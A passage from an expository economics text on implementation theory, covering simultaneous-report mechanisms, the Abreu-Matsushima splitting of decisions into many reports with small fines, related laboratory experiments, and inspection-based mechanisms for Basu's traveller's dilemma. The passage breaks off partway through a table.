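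The designer has to repeat the first four steps for every false report that could tempt someone. In the half-price contract, $x$ is no trade and $y$ is buying at 12. Step 3 holds because the seller prefers selling at 12 to selling at 5, and step 4 because she prefers selling at 5 to not selling.

The full-price contract passes every step except the second. An honest buyer with value 14 pays 14 and gains nothing. If he would lose only the fine by refusing the test offer, then whatever the test price, he will accept only an offer that leaves him with a gain, and he then prefers $z$ to the outcome of telling the truth.

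A designer could get the contract through step 2 by making both options in the test worse. Suppose a challenged buyer must either buy at 15 or pay 3 and go without. With a value of 14 he buys and loses 1, and with a value of 10 he pays the 3. The test separates the states, and an exposed liar now does worse than an honest buyer, however small $F$ is. But the payment of 3 is in effect a large fine, and a court that would refuse to enforce a large fine would probably refuse to enforce this payment too. The designer therefore has to check whether $x$ and $y$, like the fine, would really be carried out.

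When a good has many possible values, the test must also fit the size of the lie. In the main experiment of Fehr and colleagues, the fine had to exceed 85 because the test price was always 5 above the buyer's report, even if he reported 100 for a good worth 260. If the seller could name any test price above the report, she would ask for just under 260. An exposed liar would gain almost nothing by buying at that price, so in theory any fine would be enough. But he would also lose almost nothing by refusing out of anger, so the seller would do better to ask for less. At a price of 200, he would give up 60 by refusing, and even if he accepted, he would do worse than an honest buyer, who gains 70.

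### Both agents report at once

In the standard procedure, the agents report in turn. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) develops a class of two-stage mechanisms, called simultaneous report (SR) mechanisms, in which both agents report at the same time. Gans and Holden describe SR mechanisms as a simplification of Moore and Repullo's mechanisms. They use a special case to settle the biblical dispute before King Solomon, in which two women claim the same baby. Both women know who the mother is, but the king does not.

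In the first stage, the designer randomly makes one woman the proposer and the other the responder. Each says whose baby it is. If they agree, the woman they both name gets the baby. If they disagree, both pay $F$ and the proposer answers again. If her new answer matches the responder's, the woman they now both name gets the baby and the responder gets her fine back. Otherwise the baby goes to a third party.

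Gans and Holden assume that each woman most wants the baby for herself. If she cannot have it, the true mother would rather it go to a third party than to a woman who lied to get it. The other woman does not care who gets the baby if she cannot have it. Both prefer to avoid a fine.

Suppose Anna is the mother and the proposer, and Bess is the responder. For illustration, let Anna value having the baby at 100, the third party having it at 10 and Bess having it at 0. Bess values having the baby at 50 and any other outcome at 0.

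| First answers | Result | Anna | Bess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say Anna | Anna gets the baby | 100 | 0 |
| Anna says Anna, Bess says Bess | Third party gets the baby | 10 − F | −F |
| Anna says Bess, Bess says Anna | Anna corrects herself and gets the baby | 100 − F | 0 |
| Both say Bess | Bess gets the baby | 0 | 50 |

As the second row shows, once Bess has claimed the baby, Anna can only give in or send the baby to a third party, and she chooses the third party. Bess therefore cannot get the baby by lying as long as Anna tells the truth, and Anna does better by telling the truth whatever Bess says. Bess is indifferent between the baby going to the third party and going to Anna, so even the smallest fine gives her a reason to be honest.

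If Bess is the proposer, Anna again does best by telling the truth. Bess can dispute what Anna says and then either give in or hold out, but either way she pays the fine and does not get the baby.

Earlier solutions mostly used bids or auctions. Gans and Holden object that these require the true mother to value the baby more in money than the other woman does, which may be false. Their own mechanism needs only rankings, provided the fine is small enough that Anna would rather pay it and have the baby go to the third party than let Bess have the baby. In the example, the fine must be below 10. With a fine of 15, Anna would lose 5 by contradicting Bess and nothing by agreeing, so both saying "Bess" would become an equilibrium. The designer cannot work out this limit from rankings alone. In a dispute over a baby, a fine of one coin is surely below the limit, but in a dispute over something of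 little value the designer may have to know more than the rankings.

The ranking of the third outcome also matters. In the Bible, Solomon threatens to have the baby cut in two, and the true mother would rather give it up. If this mechanism used that threat and Anna were the proposer, Bess would claim the baby and Anna would give in.

### Liars who enjoy the dispute

The mechanism fails if the false claimant prefers the third outcome to the truthful one. Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, reads the story this way: one of the two women is malicious, placing no value on the baby but enjoying depriving her rival of it. Gans and Holden accept that a malicious claimant would lie unless the fine were large enough.

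Suppose Bess gains 4 when Anna loses the baby to a third party. The fine must exceed 4 to deter Bess and stay below 10 so that Anna keeps resisting. If Bess gains 12, no fine meets both conditions. The designer cannot tell from rankings which case applies.

Such malice can be very cheap in Gans and Holden's main application, smart contracts on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program on it that pays out automatically, for example to whoever completes a task. Claims are public before the ledger records them, so someone else can copy a claim, pay a higher transaction fee and collect the money first, which is known as front-running.

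The contract collects claims for a short period, which is 60 seconds in the test version. A single claimant gets paid. If there are two, one is chosen to decide whether to withdraw or insist. If that claimant withdraws, the other gets the money. If that claimant insists, the contract destroys the payment or sends it to a third party. The rightful claimant would rather see the money destroyed than paid to the copier, and therefore insists. A copier who is chosen to decide gets nothing either way. Copying therefore earns nothing and costs a transaction fee, which takes the place of the fine. The rightful claimant does not need this preference if the claim includes a binding instruction to insist.

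Gans and Holden warn that malicious agents might try to have the money destroyed. A small fine is enough to deter people who want money, but if the fee is 2 and the payment is 1,000, anyone willing to lose 2 can cost the rightful claimant 1,000. Gans and Holden later extended the idea to impersonation on Twitter and to disputes over internet domain names, where rivals may also have reasons to do harm.

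### When there is no test pair

Blockchains also need their computers, or nodes, to agree on which transactions to add next. *Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus* (Gans and Holden, 2022) uses another SR mechanism for this. Two randomly chosen nodes, a proposer and a confirmer, each submit a block of transactions. If the blocks match, the ledger adds the block and the proposer earns a reward $R$. If they differ, both nodes pay a fine $F$ and the proposer submits again. If the new block matches the confirmer's, the ledger adds it, the proposer earns $R$ and the confirmer gets the fine back. If not, the process starts again without these two nodes.

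A proposer who submits a manipulated block expects the confirmer to submit the true one. The proposer then does best to correct the block, which earns $R - F$, compared with $R$ for honesty. Apart from the fine, the outcome is the same either way, so the fine only has to break a tie between lying and honesty. Gans and Holden conclude that it can be arbitrarily small.

However, the second stage rewards the proposer for matching the confirmer, whether or not the block is true, so it does not test anyone's preferences. If both nodes expected the same false block, each would do best to submit it. Gans and Holden rule this out by assuming that the true block is the only one that both nodes know, since a node that would profit from a manipulated block keeps it private.

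This assumption fails if the same attacker controls both nodes. Suppose an attacker controls a share $s$ of all nodes, would gain $b$ from a manipulated block and knows when one of its nodes is the proposer. Gans and Holden show that attacking pays if

$$s > \frac{R+F}{R+b+F}.$$

The size of the fine matters again when the two reporters share an interest in the lie. With a reward of 10, a gain of 80 and a tiny fine, an attacker needs about 11 percent of the nodes. A fine of 30 raises this threshold to 33 percent. If all nodes must submit their blocks before they learn who the proposer is, the threshold becomes the square root of what it would otherwise be, which is 33 percent even with a tiny fine.

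### An SR mechanism for the buyer and the seller

When the buyer and the seller report at the same time, the designer has to rule out two shared lies instead of one. They might both report 10 when the good is worth 14, or both report 14 when it is worth 10. In the half-price contract, the test at 12 does not prevent the second lie. A buyer who pays 7 for a good worth 10 still gains 3, but if he contradicted the seller, he would refuse the test offer and lose $F$.

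The designer therefore has to offer the buyer something better. Suppose that when the buyer reports 10 and the seller reports 14, both pay $F$, and the buyer either buys the good at 8 or takes 4 from the seller without getting the good. If he buys, the seller gets her fine back. If the buyer reports 14 and the seller reports 10, both pay $F$ and there is no trade.

| Reports | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
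|---|---|---|
| Both report 14: trade at 7 | 7, 7 | 3, 7 |
| Both report 10: trade at 5 | 9, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller reports 14 | 6 − F, 8 (he buys) | 4 − F, −4 − F (he takes the 4) |
| Buyer reports 14, seller reports 10 | −F, −F | −F, −F |

Suppose the good is worth 14. In the test, the buyer would rather buy at 8, which gains him 6, than take 4. The seller therefore reports 14 whatever she expects him to report, because she gets 7 instead of $-F$ if he reports 14, and 8 instead of 5 if he reports less. The buyer expects this, so he reports 14 and gets 7 instead of $6 - F$.

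Now suppose the good is worth 10. In the test, the buyer would take the 4. If the fine is below 1, he does best to report 10 whatever the seller reports. Depending on the seller's report, this gives him either 5 instead of $-F$, or $4 - F$ instead of 3. The seller expects this and also reports 10. As in the dispute over the baby, the fine can be as small as the designer likes but must not be too large.

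### What the agents must believe about each other

Both agents reach the truth here in two or three steps of reasoning, all before anyone has done anything surprising. Chen, Holden and colleagues rely on this feature to prove that SR mechanisms can fully implement any social choice function under initial rationalizability if the agents have complete information.

Initial rationalizability assumes less about behaviour than subgame-perfect equilibrium. Each agent chooses sensibly given their own beliefs, and at the start believes that the others will do the same, that the others believe this of everyone else, and so on. Agents' expectations about each other's plans need not be correct. If someone makes a move that an agent had ruled out, that agent may then believe anything about what will happen next.

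To find the surviving plans, we first remove every plan that includes a choice no belief could justify, such as taking 4 when buying is worth 6. We then remove plans that make sense only if someone else might follow a removed plan, and repeat this step until no more plans can be removed. This step restricts only what agents believe at the start. A mechanism implements $f$ in this sense if every combination of surviving plans leads to the outcome that $f$ prescribes.

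The standard procedure fails this requirement, even at half price. Suppose the good is worth 14 and the seller expects the buyer to say so, but he reports 10. If she reasons by backward induction, she treats this as a slip and expects him to behave sensibly afterwards. But she could also conclude that he does not understand the rules and will refuse to buy at 12. She would then accept the lie, and a buyer who expects this will lie. A larger fine does not help, because it also increases what she would lose if he refuses.

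In the SR version, the seller reports before she sees the buyer's report, so a surprising report from him cannot affect hers. The buyer may be surprised when their reports differ, but by then he only has to choose between two outcomes, and his beliefs about the seller no longer matter.

The agents must still trust each other to choose sensibly in the test, and an angry agent may not. If a challenged buyer takes 4 instead of buying at 8, he gives up 2 and costs the seller 12, not counting the fine. He would do this if he were willing to pay about 17 cents to take a dollar from her. In the main experiment of Fehr and colleagues, a buyer willing to pay only 2 cents would have retaliated. This contract therefore makes retaliation more expensive but does not rule it out.

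The mechanism in *Correlated equilibrium implementation* requires even less reasoning from the agents. It is finite and has a single correlated equilibrium, a kind of equilibrium in which the agents' choices may depend on shared signals. Agents can reach that equilibrium over time by shifting towards the choices they regret not having made. But the mechanism works only for Maskin-monotonic rules. The half-price contract is not monotonic, for the same reason as the full-price one, so it needs a second stage.

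Chen, Holden and colleagues also show that SR mechanisms tolerate small amounts of incomplete information about the state. Gans and Holden describe this as robustness to private-value perturbations, in which agents know their own preferences but may be slightly unsure of each other's. This robustness depends on adding suitable lotteries to the mechanism, and the simple version for the two women doesn't include them.

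### SR mechanisms in the laboratory

Chen, Holden and colleagues also tested an SR mechanism with real people, who knew the state in some sessions and had incomplete information about it in others. The mechanism led people to tell the truth in both settings. They told the truth more often, and achieved more of the possible gain, than people did under a variety of other mechanisms from the literature.

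In another experiment, both parties could invest before trading, and each risked losing the benefit of its investment in later bargaining. With the SR mechanism, they invested efficiently.

Participants were willing to use the mechanism when given the choice, whereas most pairs in Fehr and colleagues' experiment opted out of the standard procedure. Fehr and colleagues also had success with a simultaneous version of their own. Together, these results suggest that simultaneous reports improve behaviour. They are weaker evidence that very small fines work, because Fehr and colleagues' simultaneous version still used a large fine.

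### When an SR mechanism needs a large fine

Although the theorem covers any social choice function, rankings and a tiny fine are not always enough, as the full-price contract shows. Suppose the buyer and the seller report at the same time. If they agree, they trade at 14 or 10. If they disagree, the buyer pays $F$ and then either buys at 12 or refuses. The seller receives $F$ if the buyer's choice supports her report and pays $F$ otherwise.

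| Reports | Good is worth 14 | Good is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 14: trade at 14 | 0, 14 | −4, 14 |
| Both report 10: trade at 10 | 4, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Buyer reports 10, seller reports 14 | 2 − F, 12 + F | −F, −F |
| Buyer reports 14, seller reports 10 | 2 − F, 12 − F | −F, F |

When the good is worth 14, the seller always does best to report 14. The buyer then gets 0 by telling the truth and $2 - F$ by lying, so the fine must exceed 2, as in the standard procedure. Simultaneous reporting does not reduce the buyer's gain from the test.

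When the good is worth 10, a larger fine can do harm. Suppose the seller reports 14. The buyer loses 4 by agreeing with her and $F$ by contradicting her. If the fine is between 4 and 14, he prefers to agree, and she prefers a price of 14 to the reward for an honest report. It is then an equilibrium for both to report 14, and the buyer pays 14 for a good worth 10. If the fine is above 14, the reward is large enough to make her report truthfully whatever he does, and the false equilibrium disappears.

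| Fine | Result in the full-price contract |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | The buyer lies when the good is worth 14 |
| Between 2 and 4 | The truth is the only equilibrium in both states |
| Between 4 and 14 | Both may report 14 when the good is worth 10 |
| Above 14 | The truth is the only equilibrium in both states |

A designer needs cardinal information to choose the fine here. A designer who knows the values can set it at 3, and one who knows only an upper bound on the prices can set it above that bound, but knowing only the rankings is not enough. In this form, an SR mechanism works with an arbitrarily small fine only if an exposed liar does no better than an honest agent, as in the half-price contract and the dispute over the baby.

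## Splitting the decision so that a small fine outweighs each piece

In the full-price contract, an exposed liar does better than an honest buyer, so the fine has to make up the difference. The designer can also keep the fine small by reducing the gain from any single lie. Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, do this by asking for the same information many times and choosing at random which answers count.

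Suppose each agent reports the state $K$ times. The designer draws a number from 1 to $K$ and chooses the outcome using only the reports with that number. A lie in one report then changes the outcome with probability $1/K$, so the liar gains at most $D/K$. A fine $F$ outweighs this gain if

$$F > \frac{D}{K}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad K > \frac{D}{F}.$$

If the stakes are 1,000 and the fine can be at most 5, the designer needs more than 200 reports from each agent.

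An agent can still lie in every report and gain the full 1,000. If the designer charged 5 for each lie, the small fines would add up to a large one, again exceeding the stakes. Abreu and Matsushima's rules therefore fine only the first agent to depart from a reference report, and only once, however many lies follow.

### A vote in 250 pieces

The Borda vote shows how this works. The designer wants $a$ in state $\theta$ and $b$ in state $\varphi$, and only agent 3's ranking differs between the two. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 each value $a$ at 600 more than $b$, and that no agent's values for any two options differ by more than 1,000. A simplified version of the mechanism has these rules:

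1. Agent 3 reports their own ranking. This is the reference report, and it points to either $\theta$ or $\varphi$.
2. At the same time, all three agents report the state 250 times, in numbered order.
3. With probability 5 percent, the designer ignores the numbered reports and picks $e$ if the reference is $\theta$ or $b$ if it is $\varphi$. Otherwise the designer draws a number from 1 to 250 and follows the majority of the three reports with that number.
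4. The agent whose numbered reports depart from the reference earliest pays 4.50. If several agents depart at the same number, each of them pays.
5. An agent who contradicts both others in a numbered report pays 0.001 for that report.

No agent can pay more than 4.75 in total.

Suppose the state is $\varphi$ and agent 3's reference report is truthful. If agents 1 and 2 both report $\theta$ all 250 times, $a$ wins instead of $b$ with probability 95 percent. That is worth 570 to each of them, so they would willingly pay 4.50 in fines to get it.

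But consider agent 1's first numbered report. If agent 1 replaces a lie there with the truth and changes nothing else, the effects are:

| First reports of the other two agents | Agent 1 loses | Agent 1 saves |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is a lie | At most 4.001 | 4.50 |
| Both are truthful | Nothing | At least 0.001 |

In the first row, another agent now departs from the reference before agent 1, so agent 1 avoids the main fine. With the change, agent 1 can lose one piece of the decision, worth at most $1{,}000/250 = 4$, and can incur the small charge for contradicting both others. In the second row, the majority is truthful anyway, so the change leaves the outcome the same and saves agent 1 the small charge.

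Agent 1 therefore does better by telling the truth in the first report, whatever the others do, which means that lying in that report is strictly dominated. The same holds for agents 2 and 3.

Suppose everyone knows that nobody will lie in the first report. The second report is then the earliest one where anyone can depart from the reference, and the same table applies to it. Once the agents rule out lies there too, they can turn to the third report, and so on. After 250 rounds of this reasoning, which theorists call iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies, only truthful reports remain and nobody pays a fine.

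The joint lie fails because agents 1 and 2 each want to avoid being the first to lie. If agent 2 plans to start lying at report 100, agent 1 wants to start at report 101. Agent 2 then wants to start even later, and this continues until neither can profitably lie in any report.

### Why the reference report is truthful

Rule 3 gives agent 3 a reason to be honest. Options $b$ and $e$ are a test pair because agent 3 prefers $e$ in state $\theta$ and $b$ in state $\varphi$. Suppose that, to agent 3, $e$ is worth 500 more than $b$ in state $\theta$, and $b$ is worth 125 more than $e$ in state $\varphi$. The reference report has a 5 percent chance of deciding, so honesty gains agent 3 an average of 25 in state $\theta$ and 6.25 in state $\varphi$. A false reference report could save agent 3 at most the fine of 4.50, so honesty is better whatever anyone puts in the numbered reports.

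Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the reference report decides the outcome and $g$ the least that an honest choice from the test pair is worth. The fine must then satisfy

$$\varepsilon g > F > \frac{D}{K}.$$

If the state affects several agents' preferences, each of them reports their own, and the designer gives each one some chance of deciding.

This arrangement sometimes gives the wrong outcome even when everyone is honest. In state $\theta$, the designer picks $e$, the worst option for agents 1 and 2, one time in twenty. To make this rarer, the designer must reduce the fine and ask for more reports. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percent, honesty is worth only 0.125 to agent 3 in state $\varphi$. The fine could then be 0.10, and $K$ would have to exceed 10,000.

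### Virtual and exact implementation

Theorists call this virtual implementation, meaning that the designer gets the intended outcome with a probability as close to 1 as desired, but not with certainty. Abreu and Matsushima prove that a designer facing three or more agents can virtually implement any social choice function under very weak conditions on preferences. Their mechanisms are finite, and the result holds even if agents randomise.

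The Borda vote is not monotonic, but the designer can implement it virtually by adding a small chance of the test pair. In state $\theta$ the designer aims for a lottery with a 95 percent chance of $a$ and a 5 percent chance of $e$. When the state changes to $\varphi$, agent 3 comes to rank this lottery below one that gives $b$ instead of $e$. The altered rule therefore passes the monotonicity test.

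*Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) shows how to remove the remaining error, so that a designer with three or more agents and arbitrarily small fines can implement any social choice function exactly. The designer uses the test lottery only if the reports conflict, so the lottery never runs when everyone is honest.

But agents who expect all the reports to agree then have no strict reason to be honest about their own preferences. A lie about them is only weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than the truth and sometimes worse. The 1994 result assumes that agents avoid such lies too. Without this assumption, a shared lie can still be a Nash equilibrium, such as all three agents reporting $\theta$ in state $\varphi$ when agent 3 has the weak preferences described earlier.

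### The mechanism of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues avoid this assumption by considering only monotonic rules, for which every Nash equilibrium of their mechanism gives the right outcome. The basic version of the mechanism uses large fines.

Each agent reports their own preferences in a first report and everyone's preferences in a second, which normally identifies the state. The designer then picks two agents at random and uses one to check the other's second report.

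In Maskin's fuel example, the authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose the state is 2, but Alice and Bob both name state 1 in their second reports, and the designer picks Alice to check Bob. The designer has prepared an outcome for each combination of a state Bob might name and a ranking Alice might report as her own. Chen and colleagues call this a challenge scheme. Since Bob named state 1, the outcome is nuclear power if Alice reports her ranking from state 2, and oil if she reports her ranking from state 1. She ranks nuclear power below oil in state 1 and above it in state 2, so she challenges Bob by reporting her true ranking and can never gain by misreporting it.

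The designer also prepares what Chen and colleagues call dictator lotteries, in which one agent's first report determines the outcome for everyone. For example, Alice's report could decide between oil and coal, a test pair for her. She does strictly better in these lotteries by telling the truth than by lying. Each lottery includes a charge that makes it worse for every agent than any ordinary outcome, so no agent wants to trigger a lottery for its own sake.

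The outcome depends on the reports as follows:

1. If both agents name the same state and the checker's first report does not challenge it, the designer carries out what $f$ prescribes for that state.
2. If the checked agent reports a combination of preferences that fits no possible state, the designer runs a dictator lottery, with equal chances for the two agents.
3. In all other cases, the designer runs a dictator lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise carries out the outcome from the challenge scheme.

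If Alice's and Bob's second reports disagree about Alice's preferences, the fines depend on her first report. If that report supports Bob's claim, she pays him $\eta$, which is more than any agent could gain from a change of outcome. Otherwise, both pay $\eta$ to the designer. The same rule applies to disagreements about Bob's preferences.

Chen and colleagues prove in three steps that every equilibrium gives the right outcome. The first step, which they call "contagion of truth", starts from Alice's first report. If she is sure to be honest about herself there, Bob must also be honest about her, because a lie would cost him more than any change of fuel could be worth. Alice must then say the same about herself in her second report to avoid a fine for contradicting him.

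The next step is to show that all agents name the same state in their second reports. If every first report is truthful, this follows from contagion. Suppose instead that Alice sometimes lies in her first report. Telling the truth is strictly better for her whenever that report affects the outcome, so her lie must have no effect. This is possible only if the second reports agree and nobody challenges them. A further argument extends this agreement to the other messages she might send.

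The last step rules out a challenge to the state that everyone names. A challenge would activate the dictator lotteries, and everyone's first report would then be honest. By contagion, the state they all name would have to be the true one. But the designer never prepares a challenge against a true report, so the state must go unchallenged. Monotonicity then guarantees that $f$ prescribes the same outcome for it as for the true state.

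### Replacing the large fines with small ones

To make the fines small, Chen and colleagues use Abreu and Matsushima's splitting method. Each agent now makes the second report $K$ times. The first copy works much as before but decides only one of the $K$ pieces. A vote decides each of the others. If all agents, or all but one, name the same state, the piece goes to the outcome $f$ prescribes for that state. Otherwise it goes to a fixed outcome.

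There are three fines. Agents pay $\gamma$ for disagreements about preferences in the first copy, $\xi$ for being the first to depart from their own first copy, and $\kappa$ for each later copy in which they contradict everyone else. With $\eta$ again as the bound on what an agent can gain from the outcome, the fines must satisfy

$$\gamma > \xi + \varepsilon\eta, \qquad \xi > \frac{\eta}{K} + \kappa, \qquad \kappa > \varepsilon\eta.$$

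The first inequality ensures that the agent tells the truth in the first copy even if a lie there would avoid paying $\xi$. The second is the condition $F > D/K$, adjusted for the small charge $\kappa$. The third ensures that no agent contradicts all the others just to trigger a lottery.

Suppose there are three agents, $\eta$ is 1,000, and no agent may pay more than 5. The designer can set $\gamma = 0.80$ and $\xi = 0.70$. With $K = 2{,}000$, one piece is worth at most 0.50. A charge of $\kappa = 0.0005$ per copy adds up to at most 1, and $\varepsilon$ can be one in four million. Even an agent who incurs every fine, including $\gamma$ four times, pays less than 5. This total excludes the charge in the dictator lotteries, which Chen and colleagues say the designer can avoid by adding very small payments elsewhere.

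The theorem applies when there are at least three agents and the rule is monotonic without the help of money, meaning that the designer can always find a test outcome that involves no payment. With two agents, it still holds if some outcome is the worst for both in every state, as in Jackson's example.

The buyer and the seller of the full-price contract cannot use this theorem, because the rule "price equals value" is not monotonic. If a third person, such as a broker, also knew the value, Abreu and Matsushima's results would apply.

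### What the designer must know to choose K

Choosing $K$ requires an upper bound on the stakes. Suppose agents 1 and 2 in the Borda vote value $a$ at 2,000 more than $b$, instead of 600. With 250 reports, each piece is worth 7.60 to them. If both lie in every report, neither wants to stop, because telling the truth in one report would save 4.50 but lose 7.60.

The designer also needs a lower bound on how much the agents care about the test pair. If agent 3 prefers $b$ to $e$ by only 50 in state $\varphi$, a 5 percent chance of deciding is worth 2.50, so agent 3 might give a false reference report to avoid a fine of 4.50.

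Chen and colleagues take both bounds from their finite list of possible utility functions, which a designer who knows only rankings does not have.

However, the designer needs only a rough upper bound on the stakes. A designer who is unsure whether they are 1,000 or 100,000 can plan for 100,000 and ask for 25,000 reports instead of 250. The fine stays at 4.50, and an honest agent can complete the whole form by writing "$\varphi$ in every report". With a single large fine, the designer would have to threaten people with a loss of more than 100,000 to be equally cautious.

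### Do people reason through so many steps?

*A Note on Abreu-Matsushima Mechanisms* (Glazer and Rosenthal, 1992) objected that people will not follow such a long chain of reasoning. Its example is a game in which two players each choose red or blue. *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* (Sefton and Yavaş, 1996) later tested a version in which each player gets 480 if both choose red, 240 if both choose blue, and nothing if their choices differ. Without the mechanism, people choose red.

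Suppose a designer wants two players to choose blue, splits the game into 100 pieces and fines whoever chooses red first. In theory, even a small fine leads both players to choose blue in every piece. Glazer and Rosenthal suspected that real players would "abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point". Here the focal point is red, the choice each player naturally expects the other to make.

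Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of step-by-step reasoning. They also pointed out that the agents report simultaneously, so nobody sees another agent's move before choosing. This avoids the paradoxes that can arise when players assume that everyone knows everyone to be rational and then see someone make an irrational move. They added that a designer could explain the logic to the players in advance, and their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would do reasonably well.

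Sefton and Yavaş tested this with 90 people at Pennsylvania State University. The players made 4, 8 or 12 choices per game, depending on the session, and each choice counted for an equal share of the payoff. Whoever chose red first paid a fine of 90, and both players paid it if they first chose red at the same point. After a practice round, everyone played 14 rounds for money, each against a new opponent.

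With 8 or 12 pieces, this fine is large enough that theory predicts players will always choose blue. With 4 pieces, a single choice of red can be worth 120, which is more than the fine, so always choosing blue is only one of many equilibria. Players chose blue more consistently with 4 pieces, the reverse of what the theory suggests. In the last round with 4 pieces, 29 of the 30 players chose blue every time. With 8 or 12 pieces, only about one in thirty did so over the last seven rounds.

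In all three sessions, players typically chose blue three or four times and then switched to red for good. This fits Glazer and Rosenthal's objection. If people follow the reasoning for only about four steps, they cover all of a game with 4 pieces but only a third of one with 12.

If agents 1 and 2 in the Borda vote behaved like this, they would tell the truth in the first four reports and lie in the other 246. Both would pay the fine, and the numbered reports would almost always lead to the wrong outcome. To stay within four steps, a designer could use only four pieces, but the theory would then require a fine above 250, a quarter of the stakes, which is smaller than the fine needed without splitting but still far from very small.

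The experiment was a hard test, because the designer was trying to make both players worse off. The Borda vote has the same difficulty for agents 1 and 2, who both gain from the lie. In other cases, people may naturally expect others to tell the truth. The experiment tested only the splitting and the fine. Its rules fixed blue as the reference, so the players did not have to trust anyone's reference report.

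Sefton and Yavaş therefore ran a second experiment with another 90 people and a fine of 160. Both players did best if both chose blue, but blue was the riskier choice. With 4 pieces, players chose blue throughout 43 percent of the time. With 8 pieces, 11 of 30 did so in the first round and none in the last. With 12 pieces, players did so 38 percent of the time. Here, going from 8 to 12 pieces did help, but most players still did not behave as predicted.

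The experimenters did not explain the reasoning to the players, partly because they feared that players would then do what they thought was expected. They also doubted that an explanation would always work, since each player must believe that the other has been convinced. Players should be easier to persuade when the fine raises both their earnings than when it leads them to a worse result.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, asked whether having players take turns helps. They compared Abreu and Matsushima's version with one by Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry, in which players see each choice before making the next and the last player to choose the unwanted option pays the fine. Players can then reason backwards from the final choice, which Glazer and Perry thought would be easier.

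Katok and colleagues used the same kind of game as in the first experiment, with payoffs of 200 and 100, ten pieces and a fine of 50. Each choice was worth at most 20, so the fine was more than twice as large as theory required.

| | Simultaneous choices | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0 of 43 games | 3 of 44 games |
| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
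| Predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Choices that avoided dominated strategies | 95% | 98% |

Taking turns did not help, and most differences between the two versions were not statistically significant. The last row of the table shows that players understood the fine itself. When players chose simultaneously, almost nobody started with the unwanted option, a mistake that one step of reasoning rules out. They had trouble only with the later steps.

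They improved with practice. At first they chose the designer's option three or four times out of ten on average, but by the last round they chose it most of the time. Progress varied widely between groups. Over the last seven rounds with simultaneous choices, one group reached the predicted outcome in 59 percent of games, while two groups never reached it. Katok and colleagues also mention an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton in which the mechanism worked better when people kept the same partner. In that game, the designer was trying to bring about the outcome that was best for both players.

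## When everyone gains from the same lie: small fines with rare checks

Nearly all the mechanisms so far work only if someone's ranking changes with the state, such as the buyer's or that of agent 3 in the Borda vote. But sometimes all the agents want the same thing in every state. The economist Kaushik Basu invented an example in 1994, which he retells in *The Traveler's Dilemma* in Scientific American. An airline has damaged identical antiques that two travellers, Lucy and Pete, bought on a remote island. Both travellers know the price and want as large a refund as possible, but the airline's manager doesn't know the price.

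Suppose the antiques cost 60 each. Lucy prefers a refund of 100 to one of 60, but she would have the same preference if hers had cost 100. The manager therefore cannot learn the price from her choice between any two outcomes, so there is no test pair. Fines that depend only on the travellers' reports do not help either, because the game would be the same at both prices.

In Basu's story, each traveller claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims match, the airline pays each traveller that amount. If they differ, it pays each the lower amount, plus a bonus of 2 for the lower claimant and minus a penalty of 2 for the higher one. If both claim 100, Lucy can switch to 99 and receive 101. The same temptation to undercut exists at every shared claim above 2, even if that claim is the true cost of the antiques. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to claim 2, whatever the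 antiques cost.

### Pay the lowest claim and check now and then

Caffera, Dubra and Figueroa (2016), in *Mechanism Design when players' Preferences and information coincide*, give them a reason to stop there. For two travellers, their mechanism works as follows:

1. Lucy and Pete each claim an amount at the same time.
2. The airline pays both of them the lower claim.
3. With a small probability $p$, the airline inspects one of the claims. If the claims match, it picks one at random. If they differ, it picks the higher one more often, say two times in three.
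4. With a small probability $d$, the inspection reveals whether the claim is true. Otherwise it reveals nothing. It never reveals the actual price.
5. A traveller pays a fine $F$ only if an inspection proves their claim false.

An inspection could be a single attempt to reach the shop. If an inspection costs 20 and the airline inspects one case in ten, the average cost is 2 per case. The airline can make this average as low as it likes by inspecting less often.

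Truth-telling is an equilibrium. If Pete claims 60, Lucy cannot get more than 60 whatever she claims, and a false claim could get her fined.

There is no other equilibrium. A traveller who claims less than 60 would do better to claim 60, which never lowers the refund and removes the risk of a fine. If one traveller claims exactly 60, the other should too, for the same reason. In any other equilibrium, both would therefore have to claim more than 60.

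Suppose the travellers make false claims, and the claims differ. The higher claimant can switch to the lower claim. The refund stays the same, but the chance that an inspection falls on them drops from two thirds to a half. If both claim the same amount, such as 100, Lucy can claim slightly less. She loses a tiny part of her refund, but the chance that an inspection falls on her drops from a half to a third. If the cut is small enough, she gains. So false claims cannot be an equilibrium.

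The fine only has to outweigh the smallest possible cut in a claim, not the 40 that each traveller gains from the shared lie.

Caffera and colleagues prove this for two or more people, provided those people do not randomise. At least two are needed because a lone traveller, with nobody to undercut, would claim the maximum. The result also holds when some, but not all, of the people agree to lie together. They also prove that the airline needs some inspections. If it never inspected when both travellers claimed 100, claiming 100 would be as safe at a price of 60 as at 100, and the shared lie would be an equilibrium.

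However, the travellers must believe that the inspections will happen. When two claims match, the manager expects them to be true and may see no point in paying for a check. Caffera and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that cheap inspections help.

### How small the steps must be

Let $h$ be the share of inspections that fall on the higher claim when the claims differ. A traveller who undercuts a tie reduces the expected fine by

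$$p\,d\,F\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the airline inspects one case in ten, one inspection in ten is conclusive, the fine is 1 and $h$ is two thirds. The saving is then $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{6}$, or about 0.0017. If the antiques cost 60 and Pete claims 100, Lucy's options include:

| Lucy's claim | Refund | Expected fine | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
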